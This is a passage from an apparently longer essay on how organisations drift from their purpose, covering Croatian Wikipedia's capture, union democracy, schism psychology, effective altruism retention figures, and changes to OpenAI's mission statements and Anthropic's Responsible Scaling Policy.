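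The finding on appointments is larger but harder to interpret. The count of accounts includes everyone who has ever edited, so it never falls. Because the model holds constant the number of people active that week, it partly compares wikis that have the same number of active editors but different numbers of former ones. A wiki whose contributors have mostly left may not need another administrator. Having more active editors in a given week made an appointment more likely. So did having more administrators already, although Shaw and Hill state the opposite in describing the result.

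The study's only evidence about goals is its count of undone edits. Shaw and Hill counted an edit as undone if the next edit put the page back exactly as it was. To leave out spam and vandalism, they counted only edits by people who had made at least five edits that stood and had no more than a quarter of their edits undone. The count therefore shows that administrators and established members disagreed about what a page should contain, but not who was right or whether the disagreement concerned the wiki's purpose. If a contributor to a wiki about a television series keeps adding invented episodes and an administrator removes them, the removals count towards oligarchy even though the administrator is defending the wiki's purpose. The count would be the same if the administrator removed accurate criticism of the series instead.

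Piotr Konieczny's *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) traced how Wikipedia developed its policy on verifying facts, and found many things that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. It covers only one policy on one very large site, so it doesn't refute Shaw and Hill's average across hundreds of smaller wikis. Individual wikis may still differ from that average. Shaw and Hill noticed that some of theirs were much more democratic than others, but did not investigate why.

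### How a faction took over Croatian Wikipedia

Hill later helped to compare the Croatian and Serbian editions of Wikipedia, which developed very differently. Croatian and Serbian are standard forms of what many linguists treat as one language. All Wikipedia editions share some basic principles, including neutrality, but each writes its own rules and chooses its own administrators. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition and slanted it towards the far right. Its article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's wartime fascist regime, called it a collection and labour camp, and gave denialists' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'. Administrators undid the work of editors who objected, and blocked many of them.

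A faction captured the Croatian edition of Wikipedia, and the edition drifted far from neutrality as a result. Because Wikipedia has a written commitment to neutrality, the case is direct evidence about whether an organisation kept to its purpose, as well as about who held power. The Serbian edition started in the same month of 2003, had about as many readers and attracted nationalists of its own, but no faction took control of it. To find out why, Kharazian, Starbird and Hill (2023), in *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, interviewed 15 people, including nine who worked mainly on one of the two editions. They concluded that three conditions together had made the capture possible.

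The Croatian edition was an attractive target because it had a large audience and its readers and editors cared about national history. The Serbo-Croatian edition had few readers, and one editor called it a place for "outcasts", which helps to explain why nobody took it over. But the Croatian and Serbian editions were about equally attractive, so attractiveness can't explain why they turned out differently.

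Newcomers also found it hard to rise in the Croatian edition. By contrast, a founder of the Serbian edition recalled making anyone who edited for a month an administrator, and letting anyone who stayed for two months appoint others. The early Serbian administrators were a mixed group, and one editor put the later balance between liberals and right-wingers at about half and half. The founders of the Croatian edition became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and for a time afterwards, one member of the group that replaced them was almost the only active person with the power to appoint others. The group promoted its friends and settled its positions in private chats. It also used fake accounts to rig elections, and gained control of the tool for detecting them.

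Finally, the Croatian edition relied on personal loyalty instead of formal rules. One editor compared its administrators to medieval lords, and even in June 2021 its page on administrators had no procedure for removing them. The Serbian edition had a removal procedure, and only people who had held an account for at least three months and edited recently could vote on administrators. It also had an active local charity, which brought outside attention. Rules only help if they also bind the people who enforce them. The Croatian administrators cited rules when it suited them, and once used a ban on hate speech to block someone who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias.

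The capture ended because other volunteers kept complaining, including on the site where Wikipedians discuss all the editions. By 2020 many of the administrators had lost their posts, and the worst offenders had lost the right to edit Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, published a critical assessment a year later. The new administrators added basic rules on their conduct, though by October 2022 they had still not adopted a policy on blocking users. The few people with authority across all the editions mostly leave each one to govern itself, which probably helps explain why ending the capture took almost ten years.

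The interviews make this account plausible but have gaps. Kharazian and colleagues don't speak the languages fluently and held the interviews in English, and two former administrators said to have been central to the capture did not reply. Everyone they interviewed already knew the outcome. It is also unclear whether weak rules led to the capture or resulted from it, since the faction may have kept rules from developing, and the page without a removal procedure dates from after the faction's fall. Serbian has 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian has 4.9 million, so the Serbian edition might have resisted better even with worse rules.

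### Opposition parties and dockworkers

The Serbian edition's mixture of liberals and right-wingers was an informal opposition. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied a formal opposition in *Union Democracy* (1956), their book on the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union with two rival parties. The parties gave members a choice of leaders who already had supporters and a programme. In most other unions, members who disliked the leadership had to build an opposition from nothing.

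The parties depended a good deal on the printers' circumstances. *Union Democracy Reexamined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2008) lists the conditions that Lipset, Trow and Coleman identified. Printers were skilled and well educated, and they socialised with each other outside work. Local branches ran their own affairs, so a rival could build a following outside headquarters. Union officials earned little more than ordinary printers, so an official who lost an election could return to the trade without much hardship.

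Few organisations could reproduce all that, and it did not last even in the printers' union. Levi and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Kay Stratton, who found that the union had drifted towards oligarchy. They also cite an earlier comparison of British and American unions by David Edelstein and Malcolm Warner, in which sitting leaders rarely lost elections and very few unions resembled the printers'.

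Levi and colleagues argue that a union can avoid oligarchy without internal parties. Their example is the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents dockworkers on the American west coast. Members repeatedly defeated its first president, Harry Bridges, on policy, even though the union looks like an oligarchy by the usual test of whether leaders lose elections. Bridges stood for the office 19 times and faced an opponent only twice. But in 1950, when he wanted the union to stay in a left-wing world federation of unions, the dockworkers' delegates voted by 63 to 9 to leave. In 1971 members went on strike against his advice.

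The union's constitution made this easier. Members vote directly on officers, contracts and strikes, and 15% of them can force a vote on recalling an officer. Officers' pay stays close to that of the dockworkers, and officers who lose an election usually go back to the docks. The dockworkers also met every day in the hall where the union handed out work, which gave them a place to argue. Members outside the docks had the same vote for international officers but less of this daily contact, and a smaller share of them voted.

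The studies disagree about whether members need an organised opposition or only the means to defeat their leaders on particular decisions. The dockworkers' case is encouraging, but Levi and colleagues chose it because it was unusual, and a research centre named after Bridges funded their working group. Member control also does not guarantee good decisions. The dockworkers' 1971 strike lasted 134 days and failed to win the terms members wanted.

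### Help from headquarters

Ordinary dockworkers could correct their leaders. Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, studied unions where most of the pressure did not come from ordinary members. Many American unions had settled into handling grievances and negotiating contracts for existing members, and did little to recruit new ones. That is close to the conservatism Michels predicted, but some local branches had broken out of it.

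Voss and Sherman compared 14 branches of three national unions in northern California and interviewed 29 organisers and officials. They looked at how many staff worked on recruitment, what members learned in training, and whether each branch used bolder tactics such as public campaigns against companies. About a third of the branches had changed thoroughly. According to Voss's later summary in *What it Takes for Unions to Enlarge Their Mission* (2013), all of these had been through a crisis that brought in new leaders. At least half of their staff came from outside the membership, nearly all with experience in other movements. These branches also received money and trained organisers from national headquarters, which in some cases had removed the old leaders and installed new ones.

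Fourteen branches are too few to separate the effects of three causes. Still, the comparison includes failures, which most studies of union revival leave out. It also complicates the idea that members protect an organisation's purpose from its officials, because in these branches both staff and members often resisted the change. Staff feared for their jobs, and members wanted the services they were used to. Someone who thinks a union exists to organise all workers will see headquarters as rescuing that purpose, but a member who joined for help with grievances could reasonably see outsiders taking over the branch.

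Levi and colleagues make a similar complaint. They accept that outside organisers may make a union more militant, but doubt that this gives workers more power inside it. The dockworkers' activists mostly came up through the membership rather than from outside, and the union still committed 30% of its budget to recruitment in 1997. A later proposal, *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018), also relies on members rather than headquarters, on the ground that entrenched leaders tend to oppose reform. But its model is built from experience and earlier cases, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

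A national union can also use its power to remove local leaders against a branch that is doing well. *Revitalizing Union Democracy* (Dimick, 2010) describes the case of United Healthcare Workers-West, a Californian branch with 150,000 members that was known for its internal democracy and its success in recruiting. It was almost certainly one of the revived branches in Voss and Sherman's study. The national union wanted to move 65,000 of the branch's members into another body. The branch's leaders said they would accept this only if members could vote on it. The next day, in January 2009, the national union removed all the leaders, who founded a rival union the day after.

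Dimick argues that American labour law favours officials in such contests. The law gives one union the sole right to represent a group of workers, channels disputes into procedures that need professional staff, and restricts strikes. Members who organise for themselves at work therefore have little bargaining power, and leaders have little reason to give way to them. British unions worked under very different law for much of their history and were more democratic. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that an organisation's surroundings may determine how well its internal rules work.

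### The few members who turn up

*Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) measured member participation, which most studies of internal democracy take for granted, in local groups of the Sierra Club. In 2003 the median group had 1,091 members, of whom 27 took part in its activities at least occasionally. Only four volunteers gave it five hours or more a week. The club elects its local leaders, but in practice a handful of people decide what a group does.

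Andrews and colleagues studied why some groups did better than others by interviewing the groups' chairs and surveying members of the elected committees. They compared up to 180 groups on how much notice officials and journalists took of them and how many members took part, and asked committee members whether their skills had improved. Friendly local politics helped a group get noticed, but money and membership numbers mattered less than one might expect. Groups with more committed volunteers had more participants, as did groups whose committees planned together and shared the work. Busy groups got more public attention. A model based on money, members and local politics explained 13% of the variation in public recognition, and adding what volunteers and leaders did raised that to 48%.

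These results measure effectiveness, and a group can be effective at something it was not set up to do. They also can't show whether elections or formal rules help, because the groups all had much the same structure. The data come from one period and largely from the chairs' own judgements, so keen volunteers may be a result of success as well as a cause. Money from the wider club made no clear difference, and may even have been associated with slightly less public recognition. This may not contradict Voss and Sherman, who found support from headquarters essential, because routine funding is very different from sending trained organisers into a branch in crisis.

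The small number of active volunteers matters more for drift than the rankings do. When only four people in a group of a thousand do most of the work, a few determined newcomers could change the group's direction without winning over the other members. Those newcomers might also keep the group going.

### Which safeguards have support

The evidence is strongest for formal limits on leaders, combined with a workable way to remove leaders from office. Serbian Wikipedia and the dockworkers' union had both, and Croatian Wikipedia suffered badly without them. These rules work only if people are willing to use them. The evidence for open entry to office comes mainly from Serbian Wikipedia. Openness can also invite outside influence, as when outside campaigns recruited voters for the Sierra Club's board elections. A short waiting period and some proof of participation, like Serbian Wikipedia's conditions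 for voting, seem a sensible compromise.

Organised opposition clearly worked for the printers, but it depended on their circumstances and eventually weakened. The dockworkers managed without parties, so parties are probably helpful but not essential. A higher body that can intervene is the most powerful of these safeguards and the least predictable. It can replace leaders whom members cannot or will not remove, but the result then depends on the higher body's own aims.

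Most AI safety organisations have no voting members, so the findings on elections and parties apply to them only loosely. The case for open recruitment to senior posts and rules for removing leaders applies better, because neither requires voting members.

Real control by members protects an organisation's purpose only if the members share that purpose. If most editors of Croatian Wikipedia had been committed nationalists, fair elections would probably have returned the same administrators. Many Californian union members preferred the services they already had to a campaign for other workers. The ordinary members of Michels's party may have been similar. Founders who want a purpose to survive even if members change their minds need some form of legal control over it, but this also makes it harder for members to revise the purpose when they have good reason to.

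## Surveys and experiments on members who leave or split off

Members who think their organisation has lost its way can stay and argue, leave one at a time, or walk out together and start again. Psychologists have studied walkouts much less than individual departures, but a few have tried to explain them. Useful figures on individual departures come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. EA supplied much of AI safety's money and staff.

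### Sani's model of schism

Fabio Sani, a social psychologist, developed a model of schism largely from the Church of England's argument over women priests. The Church voted in 1992 to ordain women, and some members thought this put an end to the Church they had joined. The model goes roughly like this:

1. The group adopts a new norm, or somebody proposes one.
2. Some members think the norm changes something central to what the group is. Plenty of churchgoers dislike a new hymn book, but few think it turns the Church into a different church.
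3. Those members conclude that the others have subverted the group's identity.
4. They identify less with the group and stop seeing it as a single body. Psychologists call this sense of unity "entitativity".
5. They think about leaving together, especially if they believe nobody will listen to them.

In *Should we stay or should we go?* (2002), Sani and Todman tested an early version of the model on 211 Church of England officials who opposed the ordination of women. In that version, officials who think others have subverted the Church's identity come to feel unheard and to see the Church as less united, and both make them more inclined to split. The officials' answers fitted the model. Sani's 2005 revision added the loss of identification and treated being heard as weakening the urge to leave.

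Offering people a platform could keep them from leaving if being heard has an effect of its own, but it may not help much if they feel unheard because they already feel betrayed. The 2002 survey can't show which is true, because a good fit only means that the answers were related in the way the model predicts. An official who had already decided to go might well start describing the Church as divided and unwilling to listen to objections. The survey also measured intentions, and many people who intend to leave a church never do.

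Sani and Reicher (2000), in *Contested identities and schisms in groups*, analysed what opponents told one another in a video and a booklet from a rally held by Forward in Faith, which opposed women priests. Its speakers and writers argued that ordaining women changed the Church's doctrine and cut it off from other Christians, and so threatened its existence. They favoured fighting from inside if they expected a chance to make their case there, and leaving if they did not. This evidence covers only campaigners' arguments, and ordinary opponents may have been less worried.

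Jerry Coyne's break with the Freedom From Religion Foundation fits the same pattern, since he resigned only after it deleted his article.

The Italian Communist Party split in 1991, after its leader, Achille Occhetto, proposed turning it into a post-communist party of the left. Its members divided into the Democratic Party of the Left and the smaller Communist Refoundation. For *When consensus fails*, Sani and Reicher (1998) interviewed 26 members of the two new parties. Members of both described their own side as true to the old party and the other side as a departure from it. The interviews took place after the split, when everyone had a choice to justify. Still, if both factions sincerely claim to be the faithful one, as the American atheists did, an accusation of betrayal is poor evidence of who drifted.

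The model also helps explain why the National Organization for Women split twice although it asked little of most members. Someone who pays only a small subscription can still believe that a new policy has turned the organization into a different group.

### Who supports a split

In *Leave or Remain?*, Mazzuca points out that Sani's model doesn't explain why the same change drives out one member and not another, and proposes moral outrage as the missing step. Two of Mazzuca's three studies concerned Britain's vote to leave the European Union. The third was an experiment that separated the anger in outrage from the contempt, and found that contempt rather than anger made people want to leave the larger group. That seems plausible, since people tend to argue with those who make them angry and give up on those they despise.

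Existing friendships and cliques also affect how groups split. Hart and Van Vugt (2006), in *From fault line to group fission*, ran one experiment with an imagined scenario and two with small groups working on tasks in a laboratory. After a conflict, the groups tended to split along the boundaries of existing subgroups. Laboratory groups have no shared history or property to divide, so the experiments probably make splitting look easier than it is.

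Commitment to the cause can also make a split more likely. In three pilot studies, *A Motivational Analysis of Group Schisms* found that people who were more committed to a goal gave more support to breaking away from a moderate group. *When "we" leave "them"* (2019) reports two studies, with 284 and 261 participants, and concludes that leaving alone and leaving as a faction have different psychological causes. People who support a schism want to found a new group, which takes more work than losing interest and no longer turning up.

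### Radical tactics and support for moderates

A split can leave a movement with a radical group and a moderate one, and campaigners disagree about whether the radicals help. In the 1960s Maynard Munger thought a noisy rabble-rouser made it easier for the Sierra Club to reach a deal. Others fear the public will blame the whole movement for what its most extreme members do.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* with two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, along with a description of another group in the same movement whose tactics and demands varied.

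Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, which made participants identify with them more. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

The result only partly supports Munger. Participants gave their opinions right after reading short descriptions that made clear which group had done what. News reports are often vaguer, and a campaign that shares a name with the saboteurs may get the blame, as Judi Bari's allies feared when they renounced tree-spiking. More support for a moderate group also doesn't necessarily mean more support for the laws it wants.

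### How many people leave effective altruism

Joey Savoie, who had worked for several EA charities, published the first well-known count of people whose commitment had faded. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (Savoie, 2018) covers 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement. All had considered themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on this, and had stayed in touch with him. He classed 16 as highly committed, meaning they gave about half their income or made an equivalent commitment, and 22 as committed at about the 10% level.

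Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at their old level, and the other 21 (55%) had become less committed. However, Savoie estimated in reply to a reader that about three-quarters of those who left the top group had only moved down to the 10% level, which would mean that only about 2 of the 16 had given up altogether. He also thought the sample understated the losses, because he tended to lose touch with people who left.

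Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected six sets of figures, including Savoie's. In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), he counted people as having dropped out if they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considers high-impact. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's events, added another set in *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* (2021).

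| Group | People | Period | How the counting worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's acquaintances | 38 | 5 years | Savoie's own knowledge | 55% less committed |
| The Centre's team in 2011 | 17 | 9 years | Todd's own estimate | 18% left, and another 12% became less involved |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 years | Colleagues went through the names | About 14% left |
| Speakers at that retreat | 24 | 6 years | Same | 4% left |
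| People who made major career changes after advice from 80,000 Hours | About 27 | About 2 years | Staff judgement | None left |
| Respondents to the 2014 EA Survey | About 1,500 | 4 years | Compared with the 885 people in the 2018 survey who said they had joined by 2014 | About 40% missing |
| Staff of EA organisations at a 2020 online conference | 129 | About 1 year | Matched accounts, then looked up the rest | About 5% left |

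Overall, Todd estimated that 10% of the most engaged and socially connected people would drop out or become less involved over five years. He estimated 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged members, and 40% for people who had pledged to give 10% of their income but were not otherwise very involved. He thought having friends and colleagues in the movement mattered more than how much someone promised to give.

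Estimates of how many people stay depend heavily on how they are counted. For the 129 staff, the Centre first matched email addresses and other details against its records, and found 70% still involved. It then looked up the rest on LinkedIn and their employers' websites, which raised the figure to about 95%. *How Long Do EAs Stay in EA?* (Hurford, 2019) found a similar problem with the EA Survey. Only 27% of those who gave an email address in 2017 used the same one in the survey a year later, but many of the others had probably changed their address or skipped the survey. Hurford put more trust in comparing the size of each year's intake, which suggested that about 60% of people stay for four or five years.

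The samples behind these figures are also too small to give much warning of a rise in departures. *Some 2021 CEA retention statistics* calculates that it would take a sample of 185 people to detect a fall in yearly retention from 95% to 90%, which would double the departure rate.

It is hard to tell whether any of this is unusual. *Retention in EA* compares the movement with several others. Its guess, based on one day's work, is that EA keeps its highly engaged members slightly better than average. One of the others is Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights project whose volunteers faced severe violence. About 20 years later, 48% of the volunteers were active in some social movement, compared with 33% of those who had applied and then withdrawn. Both figures suggest that many people stay politically active for decades. The volunteers may have been more committed to begin with, which would help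 explain the gap.

People who leave EA seem to do so mostly for ordinary reasons. Jurczyk (2019), in *Value drift in the effective altruism movement*, interviewed 18 members, and those whose values had shifted often mentioned burnout, competing values or losing touch with the community. Hurford guessed that people leave because they graduate, have children, move to another town or find a new interest. He had once identified strongly with the atheist movement but lost interest in it.

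Todd warned that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal, so past departure rates might underestimate future ones. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. *Building sustainable momentum*, by the Centre's leaders, reports that engagement with the Centre's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then grew by 20–25% in 2025. Such growth can hide many departures, because newcomers replace the people who leave.

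In the 2024 EA Survey, 86% of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and average satisfaction was 7.11 out of 10, compared with 7.26 in 2020. But the people most upset by the scandal may have left before the survey.

None of these figures measures whether people kept to their original aims, so even a movement that kept all its members could have drifted. Savoie deliberately ignored changes of cause, so someone who switched from malaria nets to AI safety counted as fully committed.

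### A change of aim without a change of mind

People in the movement have shifted their priorities a long way towards AI. In 2015 global poverty was clearly the top cause in the EA Survey. *EA Survey 2019 Series: Cause Prioritization* found that it still led, with climate change second and AI third. By 2024, when about 1,850 people rated the causes, AI had caught up with global health and poverty. AI was a top priority for 35% of respondents, and global health and poverty for 30%.

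The obvious explanation is that people changed their minds, with good reason, because AI advanced very quickly over those years. New members may also have joined because of AI. A group's average opinion can also move because people with one opinion leave faster than people with another.

Suppose a charity has 1,000 members, of whom 600 care most about poverty and 400 care most about AI. Nobody changes their mind or joins. Each year 20% of the poverty group leaves, perhaps because the talks are increasingly about AI, but only 5% of the AI group does. After five years, about 197 of the poverty group and 310 of the AI group remain, so the AI group's share of the membership has risen from 40% to 61%.

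In general, the ratio of the second group to the first after *t* years is

starting ratio × (share of the second group that stays each year / share of the first group that stays each year)^*t*.

Here that is 400/600 × (0.95/0.80)^5, or about 1.57 AI members for every poverty member.

Recruitment slows this down but does not necessarily stop it. Suppose the charity replaces everyone who leaves, and 60% of each year's recruits care most about poverty. The AI group still becomes the majority in the fourth year and eventually settles at about 73% of members. This is because members who care most about AI stay for 20 years on average, while those who care most about poverty stay for only five.

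The evidence on whether this happened in effective altruism is mixed. In the 2024 survey, highly engaged respondents wanted to give 39% of the movement's resources to long-term causes, a category that includes AI, and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents wanted to give 30% and 46%. Less engaged people are more likely to leave, so departures should push the average towards AI. But people who gave AI a high priority were hardly more likely than others to expect to stay. Their expectations may be wrong, but they don't suggest a large gap like the one in the example.

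Following the same people from year to year would settle the question, but the survey team can rarely do that. Rethink Priorities' *Engagement* reports that the average respondent can be tracked across only 1.3 surveys, which makes it very hard to distinguish people who changed from people who left.

Selective departure makes it easy for an organisation to drift, because nobody has to propose or defend a new aim. Each person who leaves may have a good private reason. Schisms have the same effect, but faster. Eubank, Gangopadahay and Weinberg (1996), in *Italian Communism in Crisis*, used records from two rounds of local party congresses and found that the hardliners were the ones who left. That would have made the remaining party more moderate even if nobody who stayed had changed their views. Likewise, when safety staff leave a company such as OpenAI, the balance of opinion inside it can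 shift without anyone who stays changing their mind.

An organisation can check for this by asking its members or staff what they think now and asking the same people again in five years, including those who have left. Todd suggested a similar study in 2020, with enough follow-up to avoid losing track of anyone.

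## What the records of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Most of the public evidence about whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept to their aims comes from the companies' own documents and from people who left. Each company has rewritten a central document several times, so comparing the versions shows which promises it dropped and when.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. An American charity has to describe its mission or main activities on its yearly tax return, and the tax authorities can use that description to judge whether it still qualifies for its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the mission statements in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 and finds five rounds of edits.

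| Return for | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way will probably do the most good for humanity as a whole, and is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", spread the benefits widely, work as part of a larger community and share its plans openly. |
| 2018 | Drops the larger community and the open sharing |
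| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | The mission is now to build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI no longer wants to help the world build safe AI, but to "develop and responsibly deploy" it. |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the mission is to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence, which gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" |

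Most of the coverage was about the word "safely". Gioino (2026) wrote in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word had been in every earlier return, but it was only in those for 2022 and 2023. The headline also counts one change too many. However, OpenAI had written about "safe AI technology" in every earlier return since 2016, so the 2024 return is the first that doesn't mention safety.

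Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, spotted the change and takes it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He points out that the change coincided with OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business, and that it is hard to hold a board to safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

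OpenAI's answer, which Gioino quotes, is that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The short sentence matches the mission in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. So for about six years OpenAI gave the public one mission and the tax authorities another, until the two matched in the 2024 return. That makes the loss of "safely" weaker evidence that OpenAI's aims changed than it looks. But the tax return leaves out the specific commitments that accompany the sentence in the Charter, such as a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to building such AI first.

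The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the mission statement probably matters more. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and had invested more than $13 billion by 2024. In late 2024 other investors put in $6.6 billion, on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more ordinary company. OpenAI could argue that the charity was still unconstrained, since it controlled the subsidiary and capped Microsoft's profits. But anyone relying on the mission statement would have learnt about five years late that OpenAI needed to earn returns for investors. The Singularity Institute's website was similarly out of date in 2004.

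The 2021 edit deserved more notice than it got. An organisation that helps the world build safe AI can succeed by publishing research or advising others, without a product of its own. One that builds and deploys AI itself needs computers, customers and a place near the front of the field, all of which cost a lot of money.

### What OpenAI talks about in public

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied a much larger body of OpenAI's writing. They collected 424 articles from its website and 180 research publications, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related words into 75 concepts, counted each concept year by year, and read the passages that mentioned ethics.

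Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used one just once. The article that used such words most announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title included one. About 17% of the research publications used such a word. Uses of "safe" and its variants on the website rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety. They think this favours technical staff and risk managers over people concerned with justice, and they call the result ethics-washing, meaning that a company uses ethical language for its reputation without being bound by it. The counts support only part of this. OpenAI's website articles rarely used the word "ethics", so the counts don't show that safety replaced ethics. The word did not appear at all before 2019, and it appeared most often in 2024, when it was used seven times.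 The yearly totals also aren't adjusted for how much OpenAI published, so some of the rise in "safe" may only reflect more articles. Words can also change meaning. "Policy" reached 143 uses in 2017 mainly because, in machine learning, a policy is the rule a program follows to choose its actions.

The study covers one company and only the texts that it chose to publish and keep online. It is still useful to compare with the tax returns, because OpenAI used the word "safe" on its website more in 2024 than in any other year but left it out of its tax return for that year. Someone who read only the website could have argued that OpenAI cared more about safety than ever, while someone who read only the tax return could have argued that it had stopped caring.

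### The people who left OpenAI

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Many accounts attribute their departure to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Amodei denied this in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, and said it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision when you could pursue your own.

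*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes that vision. Amodei thought the danger from AI depended mostly on how people built it, so a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry. It would publish its safety methods for others to copy. It would also attract staff and customers who cared about responsible conduct, so competitors would have to match it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

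By Amodei's account, the two sides shared an aim and disagreed about how to pursue it, so the split was only partly a schism. But he was writing almost six years later as the head of a competitor, and like the Italian Communists after 1991 he had a choice to justify. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth eventually divided the work between them, whereas Anthropic entered the same business as OpenAI. Amodei admits there is a "real tension" in this, because a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field.

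The next large group of safety staff left in 2024. The year before, OpenAI had set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned in April, told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had gone. In October, Miles Brundage, who advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very advanced AI, left and OpenAI closed his team. By February 2026 it had also disbanded its "mission alignment" team, according to a report in the newsletter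 Platformer that Ebrahim cites.

A company can close a team and continue its work elsewhere, as OpenAI said it was doing in 2024. People who leave angry are also more likely to explain themselves in public than people who leave for a better salary. Leike's criticism alone would be easy to discount, because he had a new employer to favour. Kokotajlo's is harder to dismiss, because he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

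The departures probably left OpenAI's staff less worried about safety on average, through the selective departure described earlier, even if everyone who left was mistaken about the company. Some of them went to Anthropic, which would have made the staff there more worried on average.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Willison also looked up Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's mission statements and found it much less interesting. Anthropic's important edits are in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy, first published in September 2023, on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher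 levels largely undefined, intending to fill them in later.

The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of the latest version.

Anthropic widened the exception that let it loosen its restrictions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

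The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists every version of the policy. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets out the safety levels and the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separates danger thresholds from the safeguards they require, makes many requirements less specific, and allows six months between full rounds of tests instead of three |
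| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping states develop weapons, splits the one for automated AI research in two, and drops the commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research, and states that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit |
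| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, ask for outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again, requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a report, and guarantees the fully unredacted text to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff |

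Several of the early changes relaxed a rule at about the time it became inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log that it finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, and the next version of its policy doubled the interval between tests. In May 2025, the
 month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it stopped requiring them to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that rushed tests were worse tests, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. These are sensible reasons, and Anthropic published every change. But a company slowly giving in to commercial pressure would produce much the same record as one fixing the faults in a new policy.

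### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 changed much more. Anthropic removed the language implying that it would stop if it could not keep the risks acceptable. It also removed the series of future safety levels. Protection against theft by hostile states, which had been required at a higher level, became something Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to do alone.

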